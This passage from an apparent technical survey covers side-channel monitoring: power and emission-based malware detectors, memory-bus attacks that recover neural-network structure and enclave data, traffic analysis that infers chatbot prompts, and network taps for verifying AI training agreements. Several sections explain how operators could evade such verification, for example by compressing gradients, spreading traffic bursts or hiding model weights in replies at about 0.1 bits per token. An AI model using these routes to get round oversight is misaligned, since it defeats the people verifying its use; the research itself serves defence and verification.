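Several of the same researchers later found that EDDIE lost accuracy when they changed the device or the surroundings, or let time pass. One cause is that clock frequencies drift. If the clock in the example above ran 1 per cent fast, so would the loop, and its peaks would be 505 kHz from the clock frequency instead of 500 kHz, with no change to the program. REMOTE, their replacement for EDDIE, divides each peak's distance from the clock frequency by the clock frequency, which gives 1/32 in both cases.

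Sehatbakhsh and colleagues tested their detector, REMOTE, on an Arduino Uno, a processor built on a reconfigurable chip and two small Linux computers. They ported the software of a syringe pump and a soldering iron's temperature controller to all four devices and attacked both programs. They also hijacked five standard programs on one device to run ransomware or flood a network with traffic, and tampered with the software of a commercial robotic arm. REMOTE detected every attack, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. These attacks test a detector much better than the artificial ones in earlier work, but REMOTE's developers chose and ran them, and assumed that the monitor had a correct profile of the clean program.

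*EMMA* (2019) uses emissions for attestation, a procedure for checking that a device's software is intact. In a common form, a verifier sends the device a challenge, which the device uses to compute a checksum of its own memory. An attacker who has altered the memory can still produce the right checksum, but needs extra time. Network delays and cache misses also affect the response time, so the verifier has to set a generous limit, and a fast attack may fit within it. A recording of the device's emissions captures the whole calculation without the network delay.

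### Medical devices and industrial controllers

In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) monitored two machines from the wall socket. One was a pharmaceutical compounder, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, and the other was a computer that controls electrical substation equipment. Both ran a version of Windows XP, and the compounder's manufacturer advised owners against installing software updates. The researchers put a 0.1-ohm resistor in the socket's neutral line, sampled the current 250,000 times a second and divided the recordings into five-second windows.

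WattsUpDoc's developers trained it on both normal and infected machines, so it is not a one-class detector. To measure its accuracy on unfamiliar malware, they trained it on half of the malware types and tested it on the other half. It classified 88.5 per cent of windows correctly on the compounder and 84.9 per cent on the substation computer.

The figures published by Clark and colleagues imply that WattsUpDoc flagged about 26 per cent of the compounder's normal windows and about 4 per cent of the substation computer's. At 26 per cent, a clean compounder would produce nearly 190 flagged windows an hour. This is a rough estimate from averages over ten tests, and a compounder in daily use may behave more regularly than one in the test, which included starting up and shutting down. Clark and colleagues conclude that there were few false alarms, because 93.5 per cent of the windows flagged on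 the compounder came from an infected machine. But about four in five of the test windows were infected, so flagging windows at random would have scored about 80 per cent.

The compounder's pump may have made the task harder. It raised the machine's total power draw by more than 30 per cent when it switched on. The most useful measurements for the classifier were averages and slow changes, which the pump also affects. On the substation computer, which has no pump, ripples between 500 and 1,000 Hz were among the most useful. WeLiveSecurity's *WattsUpDoc US hospitals trial AC power probes treat medical malware* (2015) reported that two large American hospitals were going to try the system.

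Van Aubel, Papagiannopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems*, looked for much smaller changes. They placed a probe over the processor of a Siemens S7-317 industrial controller in an ordinary office. The controller's program kept the water in a canal between two levels by switching pumps on and off. The researchers made two malicious versions of the program. One reversed the logic of the low-water signal, and the other raised the high-water limit from 10 to 12.

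Their proposed detector first checks how long the program takes, which would expose most crude changes. If the time is normal, it compares the emissions with a statistical profile. The researchers reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects the genuine program as often as it accepts the altered one. Random guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent.

| Comparison method | Reversed logic | Changed limit |
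|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences from an average trace | 48% | 50% |
| Correlation with an average trace | 18% | 50% |
| Full statistical template | 0% | 13% |

The template did better because it included how the samples vary together, as in the template attacks on instructions. The changed limit was harder to detect because the processor executed the same instructions with only one number changed. An equal error rate of 13 per cent would be too high for continuous monitoring, since a controller repeats its program constantly. The researchers discarded about 10 per cent of their traces because operating system interruptions had badly distorted them.

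### Rare but legitimate behaviour

In 2010, Sommer and Paxson raised what is probably the main objection to detecting intruders by learning normal behaviour. They were writing about computer networks, where normal activity is so open-ended that no set of recordings can cover it all. Rare but legitimate activity will therefore raise alarms.

Controllers can also trigger false alarms when they do something legitimate that nobody has recorded. Van Aubel and colleagues give the example of a power-grid controller that very occasionally has to open a circuit breaker. Vedros and colleagues point out that forcing a program through its emergency branches to record them could cause a critical failure. Someone also has to record the program again after a software update.

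The usual reply is that embedded devices run few programs and repeat them constantly. Their manufacturers may also be able to record normal behaviour more thoroughly than an outsider could. In *Thread Homeostasis*, Alsharnouby and Somayaji (2019) profiled the normal behaviour of self-driving car software during the exhaustive testing it goes through before release. Their detector monitored messages inside the computer, but a manufacturer could record emissions during the same tests.

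This reply is reasonable for a syringe pump but less convincing for larger programs. Van Aubel and colleagues acknowledge that a complex program would have too many possible behaviours to record. They suggest profiling smaller units, such as functions, and checking separately that these run in a permitted order. This helps because a program has far fewer units than possible paths. EDDIE already does something similar with loops.

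Clark and colleagues expect that WattsUpDoc would raise false alarms on an ordinary PC, whose owner can install new software and run many programs at once. A detector for such machines could look for one known activity instead of anything unusual. *MagTracer* (2023) detects illicit cryptocurrency mining this way, using the magnetic fields that GPUs emit. It does not need to profile every game or scientific program the owner might run, but it cannot be expected to detect other prohibited work. Kimpson's work on GPUs instead uses one-class detection, treating the operator's declared work as normal behaviour.

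Noise can hide small changes, because a detector must tolerate more variation to avoid false alarms. Vedros and colleagues reported in 2021 that a probe sampling 500 million times a second could detect a single injected instruction in fairly noisy surroundings without noise reduction. REMOTE also kept its accuracy behind plastic enclosures and near other electronic devices. However, Van Aubel and colleagues expected interference to be a problem at industrial sites, and they had no access to one for testing.

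### Calculating the normal signal instead of recording it

An observer who could calculate a program's expected emissions would not have to run its rare branches to record what they emit. Vedros and colleagues tried this on an Arduino Mega, which has an 8-bit processor. They recorded signals for individual instructions, then joined them in the order given by the program's machine code.

An instruction's signal also depends on the instruction before it, so the library needs an entry for each pair. The processor family has 123 instructions, so there are 15,129 possible pairs. At 1,000 recordings per pair, a complete library would hold about 15 million recordings. The researchers count 981 instructions on x86, the design used in most PCs, which would require nearly a billion. But many pairs never occur in practice, and each type of processor needs only one library.

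The test assumed that a manufacturer had updated a program of 17 instructions. The researchers trained the detector on real signals from the old version and synthetic signals from the new one, then injected either four or two malicious instructions into the new version. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious trace as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. The area was 0.980 for four instructions and 0.951 for two, compared with 0.993 for both when they trained the detector on real signals only.

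At the best threshold, the detector trained partly on synthetic signals was right 90.1 per cent of the time in the test with two injected instructions, compared with more than 99 per cent when trained on real signals. The true gap may be larger, because half of the normal traces in the test came from the old program, for which the detector had real recordings. Injected instructions are also relatively easy to detect because they delay everything that follows. The recordings were almost free of noise, and each program had only one path. *Scalable EM-Based Anomaly Detection using Generative Adversarial Networks* explores a different method, in which neural networks learn to generate the synthetic signals.

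### Attackers who know about the sensor

Clark and colleagues designed WattsUpDoc for common malware and excluded attackers who tailor their code to evade it. Such an attacker could, for example, delete the instructions that a controller follows in an emergency but leave the check for whether there is one. Van Aubel and colleagues point out that the emissions would remain normal until an emergency happened. An operator could find the deletion by simulating an emergency, but would first have to disconnect the controller from the equipment it runs, which is rarely practical.

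Because fast oscilloscopes are expensive, Van Aubel and colleagues expect engineers to make spot checks rather than monitor every controller continuously. Malware could evade these checks by staying inactive during them, but it would need code to detect a check, and the researchers argue that this code would itself change the emissions.

Malware can also imitate the power draw of normal work. NC State's *New Technique Uses Power Anomalies to ID Malware in Embedded Systems* (2019) reports that this sometimes fooled a detector that relied on an embedded device's own power readings. But the malware had to slow its data transfer by 86 to 97 per cent to do it.

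## What do memory and bus traffic reveal?

Memory traffic is easier to interpret than a current or radio trace because it consists of separate requests, while a trace adds together the activity of many circuits. A processor holds only a small part of its data at any moment and fetches the rest from memory chips over a set of wires called the memory bus. Someone who can attach a probe to those wires can record each request.

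### What encryption leaves visible

Some processors encrypt what they store in memory to protect it from people with physical access to the machine. However, Lee, Jung and colleagues point out in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) that the addresses still leave the processor unencrypted. Memory chips need the address to find the data, and ordinary chips have no circuit to decrypt addresses. An observer can therefore record each request's address, whether it is a read or a write, how much data it moves and when it happens.

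A recording of bus traffic has gaps because the processor keeps recently used data in its caches and sends a request over the bus only when the data isn't there. Writes often appear late, because the processor tends to delay them until it needs the cache space. The addresses on the bus also differ from those the program uses, so the observer has to work out how the two correspond.

Storage also limits how long the traffic can be recorded. Lee and colleagues calculate that the addresses on one common type of memory bus amount to about 4.5 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a 64-gigabyte recorder would fill up in about 14 seconds.

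### From requests to stages of work

If a program writes to a region of memory and later reads the same region, it has probably finished one stage of work and begun another that uses the result. In a neural network, each stage is a layer, which reads its own weights and the previous layer's output, then writes its output for a later layer to read. Hu, Liang and colleagues observe in *DeepSniffer* (2020) that during inference only the layers' outputs are written and then read back. The weights are only read, so an observer can tell the two apart without decrypting anything.

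Suppose the memory moves data in blocks of 64 bytes and each value takes two bytes. Between two boundaries, the observer records these requests:

| Region of memory | Requests | Values | Probable contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an earlier stage, now read | 128 reads | 4,096 | Input |
| Only ever read | 128,000 reads | 4,096,000 | Weights |
| Written now, read by a later stage | 32 writes | 993 to 1,024 | Output |

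In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input, so the number of weights is the number of inputs times the number of outputs. Dividing 4,096,000 weights by 4,096 inputs gives exactly 1,000 outputs, which is within the range in the last row, so the layer is almost certainly fully connected.

The main alternative to a fully connected layer is a convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and reuses the same weights at each position. It normally has far fewer weights than inputs times outputs. The two numbers could match only if the filter covered the whole input, and then the layer would do the same calculation as a fully connected one. The counts do not prove that the program is a neural network, because any program that multiplies 4,096 numbers by a matrix of this size would produce them.

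### Recovering a whole network

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) uses a 2018 attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh to illustrate how memory traffic can reveal a neural network's structure even when the data are encrypted. They attacked convolutional networks running on a custom accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. They located the boundaries between layers by looking for memory regions that were written and then read, and searched for every set of layer dimensions that matched the amount of traffic.

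For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, 24 possible structures fitted the observed memory traffic. One layer, for example, reads 69,984 inputs and 614,400 weights and writes 43,264 outputs. Those counts fit either 256 filters, each 5 by 5, followed by a step that shrinks the result, or 64 filters, each 10 by 10, with no such step. When Hua, Zhang and Suh trained all 24 candidates, the networks' accuracy ranged from 46.5 to 58.8 per cent, and the original was not the best. An attacker could therefore pick a good network from the candidates without knowing exactly which one was running.

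For SqueezeNet, a smaller and more complicated classifier, assuming that the repeated modules were identical reduced the number of possible structures from 329 to nine. Designers often repeat modules, but the traffic alone did not establish that these were identical.

The attack could recover information about the weights only if the accelerator avoided storing zeros. Many networks turn negative outputs into zeros, so on such a chip an attacker can count the writes to learn how many outputs were positive. If an output equals wx + b, where the attacker controls the input x, and it changes sign at x*, then wx* + b = 0, so w/b = −1/x*. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) criticises the attack for relying on special design choices like this. It also notes that the researchers took their measurements through a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit they had added themselves. *Revealing CNN Architectures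 via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) tries to narrow down the candidates using the order in which an accelerator reuses data.

GPUs are harder to analyse. Hu and colleagues point out that the 2018 method assumes all of a layer's data cross the memory bus, but a GPU's caches keep some of the data off the bus. A GPU also divides each layer into small programs called kernels. One convolutional layer can become more than ten kernels, and the software chooses among several ways of calculating the layer while the network runs.

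Their method, DeepSniffer, describes each kernel by how long it takes, how much it reads and writes, and how far back in the sequence its input was produced. Using these features alone, they misidentified about 30 per cent of kernels. They therefore used a type of neural network common in speech recognition, which also learns the order in which layers usually occur, and trained it on 80 per cent of the 8,500 random networks they had generated. Knowing the usual order helped here, just as a control-flow graph helps to track a program.

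An earlier version of the paper, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), measures error as the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the inferred sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence. The error was 1.7 per cent for VGG19, a simple chain of layers, 4.0 per cent for ResNet34, which has branches, and 13.2 per cent for the more complex NASNet-Large. On the random networks held back for validation, the error was about 8 per cent, rising to 16 per cent when the researchers added 30 per cent noise to the amounts of data read and written.

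DeepSniffer works out how the layers connect by checking which layers read addresses that earlier ones wrote. It estimates the layers' dimensions only roughly. The tests used an NVIDIA K40 GPU, and the researchers took the traffic amounts and timings from the GPU's performance counters instead of a probe. The results therefore show what an observer could infer from good bus measurements, but not how well a probe would collect them.

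### Reading words from a protected program

An enclave is a part of memory that the processor protects from all other software, including the operating system. Companies use enclaves to run sensitive programs on machines they do not control. Lee and colleagues developed Membuster, an attack on programs in Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) enclaves that uses only the addresses on the memory bus.

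The researchers targeted two programs. One, the spell checker Hunspell, looks up each word of a document in a large table. Different words are stored at different addresses, so an observer who knows the program can translate a series of addresses into a series of words. The other, Memcached, keeps frequently used data in memory, and the researchers tested it with words from emails.

| Program and text | Words recovered without extra techniques | Words recovered with the best techniques tested |
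|---|---|---|
| Hunspell, 10,000 random words | 44% | 96% |
| Hunspell, *The Wizard of Oz* | at most 21% | 85% |
| Memcached, words from emails | 34% | 82% |

The extra techniques used control of the operating system to make the caches less effective, so more requests reached the bus. A thief who runs the machine could do this, but a verifier probably could not, since few operators would give it that control. The middle column is therefore a better guide to what a verifier could learn from a probe alone.

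*The Wizard of Oz* was hard to recover because its words recur. Each distinct word appears 15.5 times on average, and without the extra techniques the attack recovered only about 0.3 of those occurrences, because the processor already had the others in its caches. For the same reason, Membuster is poorly suited to stealing an encryption key from a short loop that the processor runs repeatedly.

The accuracy figures are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers had limited access to the recording equipment and ran each test once. For Hunspell, their algorithm produced several likely versions of the document, and they scored the one closest to the original, though a real attacker would not know which one that was.

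### When equal data produce equal ciphertext

The encrypted contents can leak information too. Deterministic encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer sees two ciphertexts there and can tell when the answer changes, even without knowing which ciphertext means "yes". An observer who learns the answer once can read every later answer. A dissertation by Wilke shows that watching deterministic ciphertexts for changes can reveal information about the data in current protected systems.

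Probabilistic encryption prevents this by producing a different ciphertext each time, even if the data stay the same. It is rare on servers because their chips often have to encrypt far more memory than early enclaves did, according to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Those enclaves covered at most 256 megabytes, little enough for probabilistic encryption to be practical.

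Three studies published in autumn 2025 exploited deterministic encryption on servers. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University passively recorded encrypted memory traffic. According to Intel, they built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to data for memory locations that can hold only a few values. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted attestation keys, which a processor uses to prove that a program is running inside a genuine SGX enclave. Someone with such a key can pretend to run a program on a protected machine while running it where they can inspect it.

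Battering RAM, by researchers from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, interfered with memory requests instead of only recording them, which let the researchers read and change data in SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than 50 euros, while Lee and colleagues had found an analyser on sale for 170,000 dollars in 2019.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by a team that included some of the WireTap researchers, extended the passive attack to the newer DDR5. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack cost under $1,000 and extracted keys from Intel's newer protection system, TDX, and from AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. AMD's latest chips include a feature that hides ciphertexts from other software, but not from an observer on the bus. The attack also requires control of the operating system's core, which a machine's owner normally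 has.

The manufacturers replied that they do not claim to protect against this kind of physical attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. But according to Schneier on Security, physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

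These attacks also matter for AI oversight. A verifier could have the operator's chips attest to the software they run, but the operator has all the physical access that the attacks require. TEE.fail showed that GPU work can run outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. A verifier who relied on attestation alone would therefore have to keep the operator from tampering with the machines.

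### Hiding the access pattern

Addresses reveal information because a program usually returns to the same place for the same data. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides this pattern by moving data around and mixing real requests with dummy ones. One common design, Path ORAM, arranges memory as a tree and assigns each block of data to a random path from the root to a leaf. To use a block, the processor reads everything on its path, assigns the block to a new random path, re-encrypts everything and writes the path back. An observer with a probe would see a random path each time and could not tell whether the program was reading or writing.

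This protection greatly increases memory traffic. A tree with about a million leaves has 21 levels, so if each node on the path has room for four blocks, one request becomes 84 reads and 84 writes. Practical designs can reduce this, for example by keeping the top of the tree inside the processor, but Lee and colleagues still consider ORAM's performance overhead high enough to discourage its use in demanding applications. The slowdown would be especially harmful to a language model during decode, when the GPU already spends much of its time waiting for memory.

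ORAM also leaves the number and timing of requests visible. A training job would still produce a regular rhythm on the bus unless the memory system sent dummy traffic at a constant rate. Encryption would hide the addresses too, but memory chips would then need decryption circuits, which would make ordinary memory much more expensive.

### What a probe can reach in an AI machine

PCI Express (PCIe) is the standard link between a computer's main processor and its GPU. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone recording traffic on this link could copy entire neural networks. The traffic was unencrypted, so the recordings contained the weights as well as the commands that started each kernel.

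The researchers first ran known networks to learn which kernels belonged to which type of layer. Then they recorded an unfamiliar network as it processed a single image. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the recorded packets were useful, and many arrived out of order, but rebuilding a network took just 5 to 17 minutes. They tested three image classifiers on three consumer NVIDIA GPUs. Every copy had the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images, for example 93.59 per cent for VGG16.

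These networks were small by current standards; the largest had about 15 million weights. A version of VGG16 that took up about 500 megabytes produced too much traffic for the recorder, which could store four gigabytes in each direction. A language model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each would take up 200 gigabytes, not counting any other traffic. Zhu and colleagues suggest recording a large model's traffic in pieces, but they did not demonstrate it.

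*CloakLM* (2026) still treats Hermes as a threat to servers that run language models. It notes that the attack relies on each layer's weights being stored together in GPU memory and arriving in the order the model uses them. Its proposed defence disguises this layout. Encrypting the PCIe link would protect the weights more directly, but the size and timing of transfers would remain visible. DeepSniffer needs only that information from PCIe, and a verifier could use it to estimate a model's size as it loads.

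The K40 in the DeepSniffer tests had separate memory chips on its circuit board, with wires that a probe could in principle reach. Large AI accelerators now use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor, connected to it by very fine, short wires with no socket or connector. An observer would have to open the package and reach these wires without breaking the accelerator. PCIe, by contrast, runs through connectors and follows a published standard, and engineers can buy equipment to record it. Direct links between GPUs and network links between servers also leave the package and cross circuit boards or cables. Their protocols may be proprietary, which makes recordings harder to interpret.

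The package does not block every route to the data. *CloakLM* describes an attack called TunnelS that copies the contents of GPU memory through PCIe. An operator would probably not allow a verifier this access, because it exposes everything in memory, including the weights.

Repeated writes to the memory that holds a model's weights might be the clearest sign of training, since training updates the weights and inference only reads them. A probe on the memory bus could detect these writes, although training methods that adjust only a few weights would produce fewer of them. On a modern accelerator, the writes never leave the chip package, so a verifier has to look for their effects in the current the chip draws or in the traffic it exchanges with other chips.

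## What do encrypted network traffic and response times reveal?

An internet provider, an employer or another customer on a café's Wi-Fi can record network traffic without touching the machine that sends it. Online services encrypt almost all of this traffic but, as with encrypted memory, an observer can still count the packets and see each one's size, direction and arrival time. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), Hintz showed in 2002 that these patterns reveal which websites a person visits.

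The size stays visible because web encryption normally preserves it. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Anyone can learn C by using the same service and then subtract it. A service can prevent this by padding, which means adding meaningless bytes to each message, but padding uses bandwidth.

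### Reading a reply from the lengths of its words

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model generates it. Some send each token in its own message, while others resend the whole reply so far with the new token at the end. Suppose a service adds 100 bytes of fixed data to every message and replies "I need more details about your rash."

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
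|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including the space before a word | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Message size if sent alone (bytes) | 101 | 105 | 105 | 108 | 106 | 105 | 105 | 101 |
| Message size if the reply so far is repeated (bytes) | 101 | 106 | 111 | 119 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 136 |

An observer can recover the token lengths from either kind of message, by subtracting 100 from each size or each size from the next. A token of length 1 in the middle of a reply is almost certainly a punctuation mark, because words there start with a space. The lengths therefore also show roughly where sentences end.

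Many sentences fit the same lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, counted at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so "She has a ... and a ..." has nearly 800,000 possible completions with one of each. To pick the most likely text, they fine-tuned T5, a language model that can translate between languages, to translate lengths into text. They trained it on GPT-4's first replies in about 570,000 conversations from a public collection. One copy reconstructed the opening sentence of a reply, and another reconstructed each later sentence, using the previous one as context.

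On 10,000 test replies, the attack recovered the topic of 54.5 per cent of opening sentences and reconstructed 29 per cent very closely. For whole replies, the figures fell to 38 and 5.5 per cent. The test for a correct topic was lenient. For example, the attack counted as successful when it produced "weight loss and inflammation" for a sentence that said certain foods can help with mental focus and productivity.

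The attack works because assistants often repeat the same phrases, especially at the start of a reply. When Weiss and colleagues trained the model on ordinary web text, it recovered only 5 per cent of topics. But a model trained on GPT-4's replies also worked on Microsoft's Copilot, where it recovered the topic of 41 per cent of opening sentences from live traffic. It did worst, at 18 per cent, on OpenAI's API (the interface through which other programs use the company's models), which sent its tokens in pairs.

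### Why some replies arrive faster than others

Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Checking them takes much less time than generating them one by one. The service keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects, so text arrives in quick bursts when it is predictable and more slowly when it is surprising. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy requests, such as counting to 100, as on hard ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both.

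They ran open-source models with five speed-up methods of this kind and simulated conversations about either medical symptoms or coding. After ten messages, a classifier that used only the timing of encrypted packets picked the right topic 89.5 to 99.8 per cent of the time, depending on the method. On ChatGPT's own website, using both the timing and sizes of packets from a single reply, accuracy was 79 per cent for GPT-4 and 82 per cent for GPT-4o. Guessing the topic would be right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers also correctly identified a reply's language, out of ten, about 49 per cent of the time.

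These timing patterns can go out of date. In a simpler test with only two prompts to distinguish, Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and reused them for a month. The classifiers' success suddenly dropped to chance against GPT-3.5 and declined gradually against GPT-4, but two Claude models remained as vulnerable as before. An observer may therefore have to repeat the profiling whenever a provider changes how it runs a model.

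### Finding one topic among thousands

A real eavesdropper is more likely to be looking for one sensitive subject among everything people ask. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether this is possible, using the legality of money laundering as the subject. They sent 100 versions of the question, 100 times each, to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings and tested them on versions of the question they had held back.

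The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the detection rate. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97 per cent, and the lowest, Amazon's Nova Lite, scored 71 per cent. Packet sizes carried most of the information. They were enough for a perfect score on Mistral Large, while timing alone never scored above 64 per cent.

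Few people ask about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the precision with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. For 17 models, they projected 100 per cent precision at a detection rate of 20 per cent. This projection is fragile. If r is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate per conversation, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

The published figures imply that each test contained only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among them would make the false-alarm rate about 0.0004 and reduce the precision from 100 per cent to less than 5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these estimates conservatively.

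### What providers changed

Cloudflare, which hosts models for other companies, added random padding in response to Weiss and colleagues' attack. McDonald and Bar Or warned providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. All the main Whisper Leak results predate these fixes.

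Padding and grouping both help, but neither removes the leak entirely. For GPT-4o mini, random padding reduced the score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent on Microsoft's service, and simulated grouping of five tokens per message reduced it from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent on OpenAI's. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or think Microsoft's padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

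Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that how much encrypted traffic reveals depends on how people access a model. The chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combine padding with grouping, so an observer sees only packets of several thousand bytes. Their APIs just send tokens in groups of about two. Websites that other companies build on these APIs often pass replies to users one token at a time, which removes that protection. On one such GPT-based chatbot, a classifier picked the right one of ten medical topics 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent on the GPT-4o API.

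Zhang and colleagues then reconstructed the questions and answers, recovering about 70 per cent of the content on average. Their medical and legal questions followed a set structure, which probably made reconstruction easier than for ordinary conversation.

More recent work shows that unpadded streaming can reveal which model is running. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted interactions with ten open models on their own server. A classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and could distinguish two models built on the same base. Using the encrypted replies alone, it also identified which of six types of request, such as summarising or writing code, the user had made, with 67 per cent accuracy. A verifier could use the same method to check which model an operator is serving.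 But the classifier only had to choose among models it had already seen, and the researchers did not test it against commercial providers' padding.

Differences in response time are hard to disguise. Providers often store intermediate results for recent prompts, so a new prompt that starts with the same words as a recent one gets its first token sooner. An attacker can send guesses and time the replies to learn what other users have asked. Providers could delay the first token, but *Mirage* (2026) points out that the model keeps generating during the delay, and the accumulated tokens then arrive in a burst that reveals the delay.

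### Gradients and tokens inside a data centre

A verifier usually cares more about whether the GPUs are training a model than about what users ask. Training and inference can move very different amounts of data between machines.

In data-parallel training, several groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. Before updating the weights, they average their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. For a model with 70 billion weights, the gradients total about 140 GB per training step at two bytes each before compression, or 14 GB a second if a step takes ten seconds.

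A model that generates 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, produces only 4 kB of output a second. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that streaming adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, which raises the total to roughly 200 kB a second. The training job would still send about 70,000 times as much.

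Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting training by restricting the network links between chips. Operators would arrange their chips in small pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between them. Efficient inference needs a few dozen to the low hundreds of well-connected chips, and different pods can serve different users. Large-scale training connects thousands of chips, so the slow links between pods would delay it. Inspectors could check the cabling, and cameras could monitor it.

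The gap between training and inference traffic is much narrower inside a pod, because operators often split a large model across several GPUs, which is called model parallelism. In one common form, each GPU calculates part of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results twice per layer. Suppose the model has 80 layers and each result consists of 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. The GPUs then exchange 160 results of about 16 kB each, or 2.6 MB in total, for every token. At 1,000 tokens a second, that is 2.6 GB a second, more than 600,000 times the size of the finished text and about a fifth of the gradient traffic in the example above. Long prompts add more traffic, so volume on these links is a poor way to tell inference from training.

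An operator could also reduce the traffic from training by exchanging gradients less often, although this can make training less effective. If each copy of the model trained for 500 steps between exchanges, the 140 GB would average out at 28 MB a second. A pod of 64 GPUs would stream about as much to its users, 26 MB a second, if each GPU generated 2,000 tokens a second, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume for a fully used cluster. The gradients might still stand out as a large burst unless the operator spread them over time.

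*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, make the network traffic of the largest models look more like that of routine inference. It also notes that decentralised services can split a single request among machines in different countries, so a verifier could not watch all the traffic from one place.

### Recording the traffic with network taps

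*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, as one of six layers of verification. The taps would operate at the chip or server level and log random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips. The verifier could then rerun the declared work on the recorded inputs and check that it produces the recorded outputs. Hidden training should produce data that the declared work would not. This check is much stronger than measuring traffic volume, but it requires access to the content of the traffic.

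Compression makes traffic volume less informative. Storing each gradient in four bits instead of 16, for example, would cut the 140 GB to 35 GB. Compression is less of a problem for rerunning the work, provided the operator discloses the exact method.

Encryption is a bigger obstacle. Confidential computing gives GPUs the same kind of protection as an enclave, and *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that GPUs in this mode must encrypt everything they send one another. A tap would then record only the sizes and times of the transfers unless the operator supplied the keys. If the operator did, the samples could expose model weights, training data and users' messages.

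Cankaya and colleagues try to solve this with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same code. Their taps would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and send the verifier only hashes. The operator would keep the original data, along with any encryption keys. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking, without seeing the data itself. If the operator had misreported a fraction p of the records, k random checks would expose this with probability

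1 − (1 − p)^k

so 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

These taps are meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving the building unnoticed, but they would not stop the training itself. An operator could still smuggle out information in the model's replies, because rerunning a model does not always give exactly the same output and the check has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could therefore leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely prevent this.

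The design also needs testing in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. They argue that existing network equipment already performs similar tasks at full speed.

No published study seems to have tested an external tap on the links between GPUs. The closest is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which examined servers with eight NVIDIA GPUs. A classifier learned to recognise the traffic between GPUs training a model of 7 to 70 billion weights, as they collect one another's share of the weights and distribute the gradients. It detected training even when the researchers had altered the communication pattern to disguise it. But the readings came from the GPUs' own telemetry, which an operator could falsify.

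## How much of a neural network can be read from a chip's emissions?

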